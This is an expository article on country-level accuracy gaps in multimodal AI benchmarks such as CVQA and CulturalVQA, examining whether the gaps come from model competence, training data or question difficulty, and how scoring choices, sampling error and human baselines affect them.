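# Country-level performance gaps in multimodal AI models

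## What a country gap is and three ways to explain it

A multimodal AI model takes both images and text as input, so a user can show it a photograph of a meal and ask what the dish is. These models answer questions about some countries' food, customs, places and documents more accurately than questions about others. This difference in accuracy is the country gap. Many papers treat the gap as evidence of cultural bias in the model, which it may be, but a low score for a country can also come from the questions. The score alone is not enough to distinguish these causes.

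DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tested several commercial image-recognition services on two photographs of soap, one from a Nepalese home with a monthly income of 288 dollars and the other from a British home with a monthly income of 1,890 dollars. IBM's Watson included "soap dispenser" among its labels for the British photograph, but labelled the Nepalese one food, food product, turmeric and seasoning. Watson was an object recogniser, which labels pictures but doesn't take questions, so it is a forerunner of today's multimodal models. Gaps in both kinds of system raise the same question. Watson could have learned less about Nepalese homes, or the Nepalese photograph could have been harder. Four other services gave the British photograph labels such as sink, faucet and "bathroom accessory" without naming soap, which suggests that the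 surroundings in that photograph provided helpful clues.

### From objects to customs

The first studies of the problem all tested object recognisers. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) traced where the pictures in two popular training collections, Open Images and ImageNet, came from. The team could locate the source of about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images. About 32% of those came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. Around 45% of ImageNet's pictures came from the United States, and 1 or 2% each from China and India. The team then asked people in Hyderabad to find web pictures from their own community that matched given labels, and tested recognisers trained on the two collections on those pictures. The recogniser trained on ImageNet tended to mislabel Indian bridegrooms as chain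 mail.

Two years later DeVries and colleagues tested six systems on photographs of household objects from 264 homes in 54 countries. An answer counted as correct if a human judge found the right object among the system's top five labels. Accuracy was about 15 points higher for the United States than for Somalia or Burkina Faso, and about 10 points lower for households living on under 50 dollars a month than for those on more than 3,500. DeVries and colleagues proposed two causes. Training pictures come mostly from a few regions, and the people who collect them search in English, so they miss a wedding photograph tagged only in Hindi. They also noted that pictures labelled "refrigerators" from some poorer households may show pots and pans for keeping things cool, so a system that answered "pot" would presumably have been marked wrong.

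Since then, benchmarks have moved from testing whether models can name things to testing what they know about them. *Benchmarking Vision Language Models for Cultural Understanding* (Awal, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) showed OpenAI's GPT-4o some Nigerian beads and asked what they are a sign of. The expected answer was royalty, but GPT-4o named the object instead, replying "Coral Beads". *ValueGround* (Wang, Leiter and colleagues, 2026) asked models which of two pictures better fits how people in a country answer a survey question about values. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of pictures that differ in one socially important detail. For example, in Japan a gift plate with three painted fish is fine, but a plate with four is offensive because the word for four sounds like the word for death. The best of 21 models, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, judged both pictures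 correctly in 25.3% of pairs. Picking at random among the three possible verdicts would give about 11%.

### How a question becomes a country score

All of these recent tests are culturally grounded, meaning that the right answer depends on knowledge of a particular place as well as accurate perception of the image. Each test consists of items, and an item is one question with its image, its answer key and any answer options.

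*CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) is a good example of how people make such a benchmark. An annotator who knows the country picks an image, preferably a personal photograph, because an image from the web might already be in a model's training data. The annotator then writes a question that should be impossible to answer without the image, along with the correct answer and three plausible wrong ones. A second annotator from the same country and language group checks the result. The team collected 10,374 questions this way, with at least 200 for each pairing of country and language.

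CulturalVQA, a benchmark by Awal and colleagues, has 2,378 questions about 11 countries. The model must produce its own answer rather than choose from options. GPT-4 then judges whether the answer matches the key, which has one to five answers per question from people who know the culture. GPT-4 agreed with human judges on 79% of GPT-4o's replies. Awal and colleagues asked the question writers for questions that someone from their own culture could answer easily but an outsider would find challenging.

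A model's accuracy for a country is the share of that country's items it gets right. A country gap is the difference between two countries' accuracies, or between one country's accuracy and the average. On CulturalVQA, GPT-4o scored 76% for Brazil and 43% for Nigeria, a gap of 33 points. Nigeria's gap from the 11-country average of 61% is 18 points. These comparisons use countries as proxies for cultures, which is convenient but has drawbacks.

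A country gap describes a model's results on a particular test, and its size can vary a great deal from one test to another. *CultureVLM* (2025) also reports results for GPT-4o by continent, and these range from 88.7% for Africa to 90.9% for America, a difference of about 2 points. On CulturalVQA, the same model averages 49% for the three African countries and 72% for the three American ones, a difference of 23 points. Averaging over whole continents can hide differences between countries, but that is not the main reason for the contrast, since the CulturalVQA figures are also averaged by continent.

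### Data, competence and items

The usual explanation is that a model does badly on countries with low training-data coverage. Coverage is how much of a model's training material shows or mentions a country. *JEEM* (Kadaoui, Atwany and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers commonly attribute such disparities to skewed data. In a typical case, *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models on everyday life in 16 regions and found that average accuracy ranged from 74% for the United States to 47% for North Korea. The paper attributes this pattern to how well public training data represents each region, which is plausible, but it did not measure the coverage of any region.

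A second explanation is uneven model competence: the model knows and can do less concerning one country than another, whichever test items are used. This is compatible with the first explanation, since thin data is one possible cause of low competence, though people sometimes treat the two as rivals. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, reviewed more than 50 papers and concluded that coverage is necessary but not sufficient. The language of the question and the way a model splits text into pieces before processing it also matter, so showing that a model is weak on Ethiopia does not establish the cause.

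The real alternative to both explanations is item construction. The model may be equally competent on two countries, but the questions for one of them are harder. Awal and colleagues suspected something like this about their results for Brazil, where GPT-4o did best. They wrote that the Brazilian questions often test only coarse vision. Different people wrote each country's questions, and although they were told to make them easy for insiders and hard for outsiders, that instruction doesn't ensure that Brazilian and Nigerian writers aim for the same level of difficulty.

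Even the wording of a question can change a gap. Tan and colleagues tested the same facts in two text-only forms. The first names the region and asks the model to pick the food, sport or custom, and the second names the food, sport or custom and asks for the region. The gap between the United States and North Korea was 15 points in the first form and 42 in the second, because accuracy rose on the American items and fell on the North Korean ones. Tan and colleagues suspect that when a model does not know the answer, it gives a default one, often a well-known country. A model that answers "United States" whenever it is unsure would get American items right in the second form without knowing the facts.

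One accuracy figure per country is not enough to show why a gap exists. Suppose a model scores 70% on country A and 50% on country B, with 100 items each. Every item is either easy, such as the national dish, or hard, such as a dish served on the third day of a wedding. Two different situations could produce exactly these scores.

| Situation | Country | Easy items right | Hard items right | Accuracy |
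|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weaker on B | A | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 70% |
| Model weaker on B | B | 42 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 50% |
| Test harder for B | A | 54 of 60 | 16 of 40 | 70% |
| Test harder for B | B | 18 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 50% |

In the first situation, both tests have the same mix of easy and hard items, and the model does worse on both kinds for B. In the second, the model gets 90% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones right for either country, but B's test has more hard items. Both situations produce the same published scores, 70 for A and 50 for B. A developer who wants to close the gap should find more training material about B in the first case and leave the model unchanged in the second. Equal scores can also mislead, because a model that is weaker on B can score the same on both tests if B's test is easier.

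The same problem arises with text-only models. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Masked Advantage* that lower accuracy on a separate pool of questions may just mean that those questions are harder. They therefore use a Rasch model to estimate difficulty and ability jointly. This is a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty.

Comparing models can help explain a country gap. On CulturalVQA's American questions, InternVL 1.5, the strongest freely downloadable model tested, and GPT-4o scored roughly the same, at 71% and 67%. On the Ethiopian questions, InternVL fell to 27% and GPT-4o only to 56%. Both models answered the same questions, so if the Ethiopian ones were merely harder, and harder in the same way for both, the two scores should have dropped by similar amounts. Instead, InternVL's dropped by about 45 points and GPT-4o's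 by about 10. The part of a country gap that differs between models is called the model-by-country interaction, and here it is strong evidence that InternVL was less competent on Ethiopia than GPT-4o was. The comparison doesn't explain GPT-4o's own 10-point drop.

Item difficulty is awkward to measure directly, so Awal and colleagues used question length as a proxy, assuming that longer questions need subtler knowledge. They found only a weak link between length and accuracy for most models, though for GPT-4o and Gemini the correlation across countries was a moderate −0.52. They concluded that length does not explain the disparity. That seems right, but the result reveals little about difficulty, because short questions can also be hard. One of the Indian items shows a cow and asks, "Which planet is the above animal compared with?" The question is eight words long, below the average for the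 set, and GPT-4o answered Jupiter where the answer key has Earth.

An item can also be easy for some people and hard for others. Kadaoui and colleagues gave annotators from four Arab countries the same photograph of Omani halwa, a Gulf dessert. The Emirati annotator named it, the Jordanian mistook it for another dessert, karawya, and the Egyptian and the Moroccan both described something made of chocolate. This is an anecdote based on one picture and four captions, but it shows the problem with treating difficulty as a fixed property of an item.

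The explanations can also overlap. Awal and colleagues found their images through a collection of English-language web pages, and they acknowledge that this limited which concepts their annotators could write about. If the English web has little on a country, a model trained on it may learn little about that country, and a test built from it may end up with stranger or worse items. Both effects could lower the country's score at the same time.

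### What "cultural bias" can refer to

Papers use "country gap" to mean at least three things. Shankar and colleagues meant that training datasets are heavily skewed towards America and Europe. Anyone can check that claim by counting the pictures from each country, without running a model.

Other papers attribute the gap to a skew in the model. *World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) showed ten models dishes from 30 countries on a plain white background and asked where each came from. The models often misattributed African and Asian dishes to India or China, and European and North American ones to the United States. This pattern is better evidence of a skew in the model than a low score is, because hard items alone would produce errors without concentrating them on the same few countries. *See It from My Perspective* (2024) also treats "Western bias" as a property of the model,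 but measures it on Western and East Asian examples from existing benchmarks, so its results also reflect any differences in difficulty between those examples.

A benchmark can also be skewed. Bagheri Nezhad describes how translated tests carry over the English originals' assumptions about what counts as common knowledge. The 2017 object labels had the same flaw. The helpers in Hyderabad struggled to find a picture from their own community for "infielder", a baseball position. Coverage can be uneven too. The NormViz test has 410 picture pairs for Vietnam and 92 for the United States, so Vietnamese customs count more than four times as much as American ones in its overall score. Yerukola and colleagues explain this partly by the older benchmarks from which they took the customs, and partly by a theory that some cultures put more of their meaning into gestures and settings that a camera can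 capture.

Confusing these senses leads to errors even with simple numbers. CulturalVQA reports a 29.7% performance gap between GPT-4o and InternVL on the same Ethiopian questions. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (Al Nazi, Shahariar and colleagues, 2025) says that earlier work has documented "severe cultural biases" in vision language models, and cites the figure as a performance gap for Ethiopia. Because the sentence is about geographic disparities, the figure reads as a gap between Ethiopia and other countries.

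## Measuring the gap and its uncertainty

Anyone who measures a country gap has to choose how to score answers, which countries to include, how to summarize their scores and which confidence interval to use. Each choice can change the size of the gap, and some can reverse it.

### Scoring the answers

A model's accuracy depends on how it has to answer. In 2024 Romero and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, the CVQA questions with four answer options each, and it got 49.6% right. When they hid the options and counted whichever of the four phrases the model rated most probable as its answer, accuracy fell to 30%, 5 points above blind guessing. Country gaps tend to shrink when scores are this low, since a model that gets almost everything wrong can't do much worse on one country than on another. The small model PaliGemma 2 3B got 0.0% right on the picture pairs that Yerukola and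 colleagues published in September 2026, so the fact that it had practically no country gap isn't evidence that it handles countries equally well.

Guessing can also distort a gap if one country's items have more options than another's. A blind guesser gets 50% of two-option questions right but only 25% of four-option ones. The usual correction rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect paper still scores 100%. For items with k options:

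corrected score = (accuracy − 1/k) ÷ (1 − 1/k)

Correcting for random guessing can reverse the order of two countries. If a model gets 60% on country A's two-option questions and 55% on country B's four-option questions, the corrected scores are 20% for A and 40% for B. If all questions for both countries have four options, as in CVQA, the correction keeps their order and makes the gap between them a third larger. The correction is accurate only if the model picks at random from all the options when it doesn't know the answer, which isn't true of a model that has a default guess or can rule out two implausible options.

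### CVQA in detail

CVQA has about two questions for each of its 5,239 images. The questions cover 30 countries and 31 languages in 39 country-language pairs, such as Kenya with Swahili. The guidelines allowed at most three authors per pair, and the project had 76 annotators in total. Authors wrote each question in both the local language and English. Second annotators checked for typos, questions with nothing cultural about them and questions that could be answered without the image.

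GPT-4o had the best results in 2024, with 75.4% on the English versions and 74.3% on the local-language ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash did slightly better in the local languages (68.5%) than in English (66.9%). The open models dropped much more, LLaVA from 49.6% to 35.5% and InstructBLIP from 49.0% to 31.9%. For LLaVA, Brazil and Mongolia were 21 points apart in English (61% and 40%) and 24 points apart in Portuguese and Mongolian (51% and 28%). More recent scores for small open models are available only as overall averages. In *Multilingual Training and Evaluation Resources for Vision-Language Models* (2026), models built on Llama and Qwen3 language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters scored between 44% and 50%, about the same as LLaVA two years earlier.

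Romero and colleagues also tested whether scores depended on naming the country in the prompt or on where the image came from. For the six open models, naming the country changed the average English score by less than 3 points, and four of the six did slightly worse with it named. English scores on the annotators' own photographs and on images from the web differed by under 2 points for every model, and two models did better on the personal photographs. That is mildly reassuring about leakage from training data, but the two sets of images differ in subject, because annotators mostly had their own pictures of food and had to go to the web for celebrities.

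The subject of a question mattered far more. LLaVA correctly answered 58.9% of the English questions about people and everyday life, but 44.5% of those about pop culture. Annotators didn't have to keep the same mix of subjects in every country, so a country with more pop culture questions is at a disadvantage.

Despite their different sizes, the models tended to score high and low on the same pairs. This agreement makes it unlikely that one model's quirks caused a low score, but it can't show that another 200 questions about the same country would produce the same result. All the models answered the same questions, so an unlucky batch of hard ones would lower all their scores. Romero and colleagues warn that some regions contributed simpler "what is" questions than others, and that comparing countries "might not always be fair".

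### Which countries, and in what groups

CVQA covers France only through Breton speakers and Nigeria only through Igbo speakers, so their scores may not represent either country as a whole. It doesn't include the United States or Britain, so it can't be used to measure how far other countries lag behind them. An average over its 39 country-language pairs also counts India six times and Indonesia four times. Romero and colleagues report LLaVA's English score as 49.6% in one table and 48.9% in another, possibly because one averages over pairs and the other over questions.

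Grouping countries into regions makes the problem worse. *From Local Concepts to Universals* (Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called GlobalRG. In its grounding task, a model receives a picture and the name of a local object, such as a molinillo (a Mexican whisk), and must draw a box around the object. The answer is correct if the overlap between the model's box and the annotator's is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover. Averaged over five models, accuracy was 64.6% for North America, 47.0% for Latin America and 44.5% for Europe. Bhatia and colleagues thought this might mean that the models' training images came mostly from North America.

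However, "North America" in this task is Canada alone, with 26 images, and "Europe" is Poland and Russia, with 77. The whole task has only 591 images. The same labels cover different countries in GlobalRG's other task, in which models find pictures of things like breakfasts and funerals. There, North America includes the United States, and Europe has 13 countries. If a single model had produced the grounding scores, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point lead of "North America" over "Europe" would run from about −1 to 42 points. Averaging over five models narrows the interval somewhat, but the average still uses only 26 Canadian images.

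Grouping countries by region can also hide differences between them. The four general-purpose models in the grounding task did worst on South East Asia (here, Vietnam and the Philippines). All four did poorly on Vietnam, but Grounding DINO, a model built for finding objects, did well on the Philippines. Bhatia and colleagues took the Vietnamese results as a sign that training datasets contain too little from Vietnam. That may be true, but human annotators agreed less about where to draw the boxes for Vietnam than for any of the other 14 countries, so its objects may also be harder to outline.

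Some benchmarks cover only one country, and their scores can't be compared directly with those from other benchmarks. For *PUMA*, Dadas, Perełkiewicz and colleagues (2026) wrote 900 tasks about Poland and the Polish language, 100 in each of nine categories of image, audio and document tasks. In August 2026 they reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 82% of the picture questions on Polish history and culture. If the same model scored 70% on a Korean benchmark, the 12-point difference would not show that it knows Poland better than Korea, because the two sets of questions have different authors, topics and marking rules.

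The marking method alone can change a model's score considerably. Under PUMA's strict score, a reply earns a point only if it satisfies every rule the annotator wrote for that question, such as containing certain words. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 40% on the picture questions about contemporary Polish life under the strict score and 51% with partial credit. Dadas and colleagues also replaced 28 questions and substantially reworked 57 after running frontier models on their draft and reading the logs. Another team might have stopped at an easier or harder test. PUMA is better suited to comparing models on Poland, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 70% on history and culture, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 82%.

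### Summarising many countries in one number

Even a model with no country gap will get different scores for different countries, because each test is only a sample of the possible questions. The standard error measures how far this sampling typically moves a score from the true accuracy. For a true accuracy p and n independent questions, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3.2 percentage points for an accuracy of 70% and 200 questions.

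On a benchmark the size of CVQA, with 39 groups of 200 questions, suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% for every group. Its best score will still be about 14 points above its worst on average, and about one time in twenty the gap will be 18 points or more. A paper could easily present a gap of that size as a serious disparity. The table shows the average values that noise alone produces for four common summaries.

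| Summary | 10 groups | 39 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Best score minus worst score | 10 points | 14 points |
| Standard deviation of the scores | 3.2 points | 3.2 points |
| Worst score | 65% | 63% |
| Distance from the mean, for one country picked beforehand | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |

The range, which is the highest score minus the lowest, is the easiest summary to understand, but it ignores every country in between and grows as a benchmark adds countries. The ranges of an 11-country test and a 39-pair test are therefore not comparable.

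The standard deviation uses all the countries and allows a simple correction for noise. If the scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and noise alone has one of 3.2, subtracting the variances gives 64 − 10.2 = 53.8, so the corrected standard deviation is 7.3 points. However, the standard deviation doesn't show which countries do badly.

A developer who wants to guarantee a minimum quality everywhere will care most about the country where the model performs worst. That country's score is biased downwards, because the lowest score usually reflects some chance error as well as a real weakness in the model. One remedy is to identify the lowest-scoring country using half of the questions and measure the model's accuracy for that country on the other half.

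Distance from the mean is a suitable measure for someone interested in one country, provided they chose the country before looking at the results. Yerukola and colleagues reported a cruder version of it in September 2026 for 21 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each of 16 countries, they counted how many models were less accurate for that country than they were overall. The count was 17 for Kenya and India, 16 for Indonesia, and 15 for China, Peru, Vietnam and the United States. It was between 3 and 6 for Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and France. They concluded that models struggle most with the Global South and non-Western regions. The pattern is less consistent than that, since the United States is near the top of the list and Egypt is near the bottom. A model that falls short by half a point also counts the same as one that falls short by ten. The result for the United States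 is based on less than a quarter as many picture pairs as the result for Vietnam, so at an accuracy of 20%, the standard error would be 4.2 points for the United States and 2.0 for Vietnam.

### Confidence intervals

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard formulas for tests of language models, and they work equally well for questions about pictures. The 95% confidence interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 70% plus or minus 6.4 points in the example above. For a gap between two countries, the standard errors combine as √(SE₁² + SE₂²). This gives a standard error of 4.6 points, so the gap's interval is plus or minus 9 points.

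Miller recommends comparing two models question by question when they answer the same questions, because both tend to fail on the hard ones and this shared variation cancels out when their scores are subtracted. Two countries normally have different questions, which can't be paired this way, so a gap between countries is noisier than a gap between two models on a test of the same size.

The 9-point margin applies to two countries that the analyst picked in advance. The 39 groups form 741 pairs, and at the usual 5% error rate around 37 of these would look significant even for a model with no gap. Model rankings have the same problem. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed one public leaderboard and found that a third of the differences between neighbouring models were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

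The normal approximation behind the 1.96 also breaks down on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. A model that gets every question right would even get an interval of zero width. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which for a score p̂ is:

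( p̂ + z²/2n ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) ÷ ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

For 140 correct answers out of 200, the Wilson interval is 63% to 76%, nearly the same as the ordinary interval. For 17 correct out of Canada's 26 images, it is 46% to 81%. For 26 out of 26, it would be 87% to 100%, while the ordinary formula would give 100% with no margin of error. Bowyer and colleagues also point out that a benchmark's large overall size doesn't make estimates for its subsets more precise. CVQA has more than 10,000 questions, but an estimate for Mongolia can only use the Mongolian ones.

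Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polytropos*, had GPT-4.1-mini name the culture of museum objects from photographs. In November 2026 they reported accuracies of 80% for East Asia and 25% for the Americas, a gap of 55 points with a 95% interval of 43 to 67. They calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing new samples of objects from the collection. The gap is far too large to be noise, but its meaning is less clear, because 99 of the 100 objects from "the Americas" have their culture recorded as "American", and the model often mistook American work for European.

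### Questions that share an image or an author

All these formulas treat questions as independent, but many are related. If a model doesn't recognise the festival in a CVQA photograph, it will probably get both questions about the photograph wrong. In the extreme case, where a model always gets both questions on an image right or both wrong, 200 questions provide only as much information as 100 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 3.2 to 4.6 points.

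Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error. For every two questions in the same cluster, one multiplies the first question's deviation from the average score by the second's. The sum of these products, divided by n², is then added to the squared ordinary standard error:

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) )

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different questions from one cluster, each 1 or 0, and s̄ is the average score. The products are positive when the model gets both questions right or both wrong, which widens the interval. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On a set of maths problems that appear in several languages, it was nearly twice the ordinary one. The NormViz pictures are also clustered, with 3,272 pairs illustrating 1,140 norms.

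Authors are a bigger worry than images because each country has only two or three, too few for their habits to average out. One may ask about obscure regional dishes and another about the national football team. Suppose two people write 100 questions each, and the difficulty of questions varies between authors with a standard deviation of 5 points. This contributes a standard error of 5/√2, or 3.5 points, to the country's score. Combined with the original 3.2, the standard error becomes 4.8 points, and the best-to-worst range that noise alone produces across 39 groups grows from 14 to about 21 points. That is as large as LLaVA's gap between Brazil and Mongolia in English, which would otherwise look too big for chance.

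The 5 points are only an illustration, and the true figure is hard to estimate with so few authors. The clustered formula doesn't solve this. In simulations with few questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered intervals also contained the true value less often than they should. More authors per country would help more than additional questions from the same two people.

### The noise-floor check

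Another approach is to run the whole procedure where no real gap exists and measure the difference that appears. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, October 2026) did this for text-only models, using a score from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a model prefers stereotyped sentences to counter-stereotyped ones. Researchers often translate such sentences from English and treat a lower score in the new language as a sign of less bias. Kumar reworded the English sentences, mainly by machine-translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and scored them again. The language and meaning stayed the same, but the average score moved by 0.008, which Kumar calls the noise floor. The drop from English to Spanish was 0.007, no larger than the noise floor, while the drop from English to Hindi was 0.030.

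Kumar also tested whether the method could detect a real difference by adding shifts of known size to the reworded results. With about 360 items per language, it detected a shift of 0.04 in 70% of runs, but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. Detecting the smaller shift reliably would take about 850 items. Finding no gap between two countries is therefore weak evidence that none exists if the test had too few items.

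The same idea applies to country gaps. An analyst can pool the questions from all 39 groups, randomly reassign them to groups of the original sizes, and record the difference between the best and worst group. Repeating this a thousand times shows how large a gap can arise by chance. Questions about the same image have to stay together, and ideally so do questions by the same author, or the analysis will underestimate the gap expected by chance. A simpler check is to split one country's questions by author. If a model scores 10 points higher on one Kenyan author's questions than on another's, a 10-point gap between Kenya and Brazil could reflect who wrote the questions rather than anything about Kenya.

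## Comparing models with people from each country

A gap between countries that is too large to be chance may still arise because some countries' questions are harder. One way to check is to have people from each country answer the questions about their own country, and mark their answers by the same rules as the model's. If Nigerians score 62% on the Nigerian questions, a model's 43% is only 19 points below the human score. CulturalVQA includes a human score for each of its 11 countries, and comparing GPT-4o with these scores changes which country the model appears to serve worst.

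### CulturalVQA in detail

Awal and colleagues started from CANDLE, a collection of 1.1 million statements about cultures that other researchers had extracted from English-language web pages. They followed the links to those pages, collected the pictures, and used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to discard irrelevant ones. On a hand-checked sample, 92% of the pictures that passed were relevant overall, but the filter could still have worked worse for Rwanda than for Germany. The question writers then rejected 20% of the pictures they saw.

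GPT-4 wrote the questions for an early version of the test and scored above 90% on them for countries such as India, Germany and Poland. The team found that a coarse look at the picture was enough to answer these questions, so they switched to human writers. On the final questions, GPT-4o scored 70% for India and 62% for Germany. A country's score can evidently change by 20 or 30 points depending on who writes the test.

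Each of the 66 annotators was a native of their country or had lived there for at least 18 years. Germany had 11 annotators, while Ethiopia, Iran and Turkey had four each. Amazon's crowdsourcing platform had almost no willing workers outside the United States, Canada, India and Brazil, so the team found the others through Masakhane, an African language-technology organisation, and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. Crowd workers and members of research communities may well write different kinds of question, which is another reason to doubt that the 11 tests are equally hard.

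Each question had to be easy for insiders and hard for outsiders, depend on the picture, and have a single correct answer. Annotators from the same country then answered in a few words, using local names for local things ("naan" rather than "bread"). They wrote 7,206 answers to the 2,378 questions.

GPT-4 rated each reply as either correct and precise or not. Its ratings agreed with those of human judges on 79% of GPT-4o's replies, 76% of InternVL's and 73% of Gemini's. Disagreement on that scale can make a country gap look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose GPT-4 is wrong about 21% of replies, and equally often about good and bad ones. A model with a true accuracy of p then scores 0.79p + 0.21(1 − p), which is 0.21 + 0.58p, so a true gap of 20 points shows up as less than 12. If GPT-4 instead rejects good answers mainly when they are in Yoruba or Kinyarwanda, it creates a gap where none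 exists. Five people also rated each of the three models' answers to the Indian questions, and they tended to give higher ratings than GPT-4 did. It is unknown whether the same holds for Nigeria or Rwanda.

These scores are out of date because they come from the closed models of 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0). The weakness on African cultures persists, however. *Afri-MCQA* (2026), a benchmark written by native speakers of African languages, found poor results across the cultures it covers and near-zero accuracy on open-ended questions in those languages. The 2024 scores are still useful because they can be compared with human scores.

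### How people's answers become a score

The human reference score in CulturalVQA covers the 1,455 questions with at least three answers. The marker grades each person's answer as correct or incorrect, using the other people's answers as the answer key, and the score is the average of these grades.

Suppose three Turks name the dish in a picture, and two of them give the same name while the third gives a different one. The human score for that question is 67%, because two of the three answers match another person's. If all three agree, the score is 100%. If they give three different answers, it is 0%, even if all three are right.

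The score therefore measures agreement, which is related to knowledge but not the same, so four people who share a mistake would get a perfect score. The number of annotators also matters, since Iran's high score reflects agreement among at most four people, who may have had similar backgrounds.

The scoring also tends to favor models, because a model's reply is normally compared with every answer in the key, while a person's answer is compared with every answer except their own. In the Turkish example, a model gets credit for either name, so it can score 100% on a question where people score 67%. A model that answered exactly like a fourth Turkish person could therefore beat the human reference score without knowing any more than the people did. This advantage is largest where people disagree most, so the scores will tend to understate how far models fall short of people in those countries.

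The annotators and the models also got different instructions. The annotators had a page of rules with examples of good and bad answers, while the models had a short prompt asking for a precise, culturally specific response. When Awal and colleagues added one worked example per country to GPT-4o's prompt, its accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points for Germany, Ethiopia and Nigeria, but barely rose or fell for Brazil, China, India and Rwanda. So part of the Nigerian shortfall may come from the original prompt not showing what kind of answer the annotators had in mind.

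Despite these flaws, people from the country are a much better baseline than people in general. In *Crossroads of Continents* (2024), 14 participants tried to identify where culturally typical pictures came from. The best participant named the right country 47% of the time and the worst 4%, though all of them named the right continent at least 69% of the time. The average score of such a group is a poor measure of how hard a country's pictures are for someone who grew up there.

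### Nigeria, Rwanda and Iran

GPT-4o's accuracy was lowest for Nigeria, followed by Rwanda, and was 14 points higher for Iran than for Nigeria. The human reference scores also differ widely, from 56% for Rwanda to over 80% for Iran, and ranking countries by the gap between human and model scores gives a different order.

| Country | Questions (inferred) | GPT-4o accuracy | 95% interval | Human reference score | Shortfall |
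|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 342 | 43.3% | 38 to 49% | 62% | about 18 points |
| Rwanda | 181 | 46.4% | 39 to 54% | 56% | about 10 points |
| Iran | 115 | 57.4% | 48 to 66% | over 80% | over 22 points |

Iran ranks best of the three countries by the first measure and worst by the second, while Rwanda moves from the middle to the best. A developer who could afford to improve the model for only one of them would choose Nigeria by the first measure and Iran by the second.

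Subtracting one score from the other isn't quite fair, because the model's score covers all of a country's questions and the human score covers only those with three or more answers. Awal and colleagues made their own comparison of models and people by country and found broadly similar results. The best closed model trailed people by more than 10 points in Iran, Nigeria, India, Turkey and Ethiopia, and by less than 7 in Canada and the United States. Rwanda, which has the second-lowest accuracy, is not on the list of countries with large shortfalls. In Brazil the difference was only about 2 points, so GPT-4o's 76% there was close to Brazilians' own score.

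How the countries compare also depends on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. GPT-4o reached 83% of the human score for Rwanda and 70% for Nigeria. For Iran, it reached between 68 and 72%, depending on the exact human score, which is between 80 and 85%. Iran and Nigeria are therefore nearly tied when the gap is measured as a ratio.

Sampling error makes the new ranking even less certain. Accuracy alone separates Nigeria from Iran fairly clearly, since the 14-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. The shortfalls have wider margins because the human scores are uncertain too. If the 1,455 questions are spread across countries in proportion, Iran's human score is based on about 70 of them and Nigeria's on about 210. With those counts, and treating the human and model scores as independent, I get a margin of around 15 points for the difference between the Iranian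 and Nigerian shortfalls, which is at least 4 points. This rough margin could be too wide, since people and models partly miss the same questions, or too narrow, since only a handful of people answered. Still, once human scores are included, the difference between Nigeria and Iran seems too small to rank them. This is enough reason to distrust the original ranking, but not to conclude that Iran is worse off.

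### How many questions each country has

The question counts in the table are inferred from the published percentages. GPT-4o's 61.54% for Germany is 24 out of 39, and other models' scores of 48.72%, 41.03% and 38.46% are 19, 16 and 15 out of 39. All the German scores fit a denominator of 39, so Germany very probably has 39 questions. The Ethiopian scores fit a denominator of 94. The inferred counts for all the countries add up to less than 2,378, which suggests that the published scores leave out some questions.

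With 39 questions, the Wilson interval for Germany runs from 46% to 75%, so GPT-4o's accuracy on German culture could lie nearly anywhere in the table, from about Rwanda's score almost to Brazil's. Ethiopia's score of 56% has an interval of 46 to 66%, which overlaps with the intervals of both Nigeria and the United States (61 to 72%). The human reference score for Germany would be based on about two dozen questions if Germany has its proportional share of the 1,455.

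### What the correlation shows

Across the 11 countries, people's scores and models' scores have a correlation of 0.75. Awal and colleagues took this strong correlation as a sign that what affects people's performance also affects the models'. If so, some of the gap between countries comes from the questions or their marking, because a lack of training data about Nigeria presumably doesn't explain why Nigerians do badly on Nigerian questions.

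It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains. The squared correlation is 0.56, so human scores statistically account for a little over half of the variation in model scores. But with only 11 countries, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.75 runs from roughly 0.27 to 0.93. Part of the correlation may also come from the marking. GPT-4 marks the answers from both people and models, largely against the same reference answers, so if it fails to recognise a Yoruba word, both scores will fall.

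A high correlation also does not mean that a model serves every country equally well. If people score 60, 70 and 80% in three countries and a model scores 40, 55 and 70%, the correlation is a perfect 1, yet the model falls short by 20 points in the first country and 10 in the last. Correlation ignores the overall distance between the two sets of scores and how widely each is spread. Who is worse served depends on the shortfalls.

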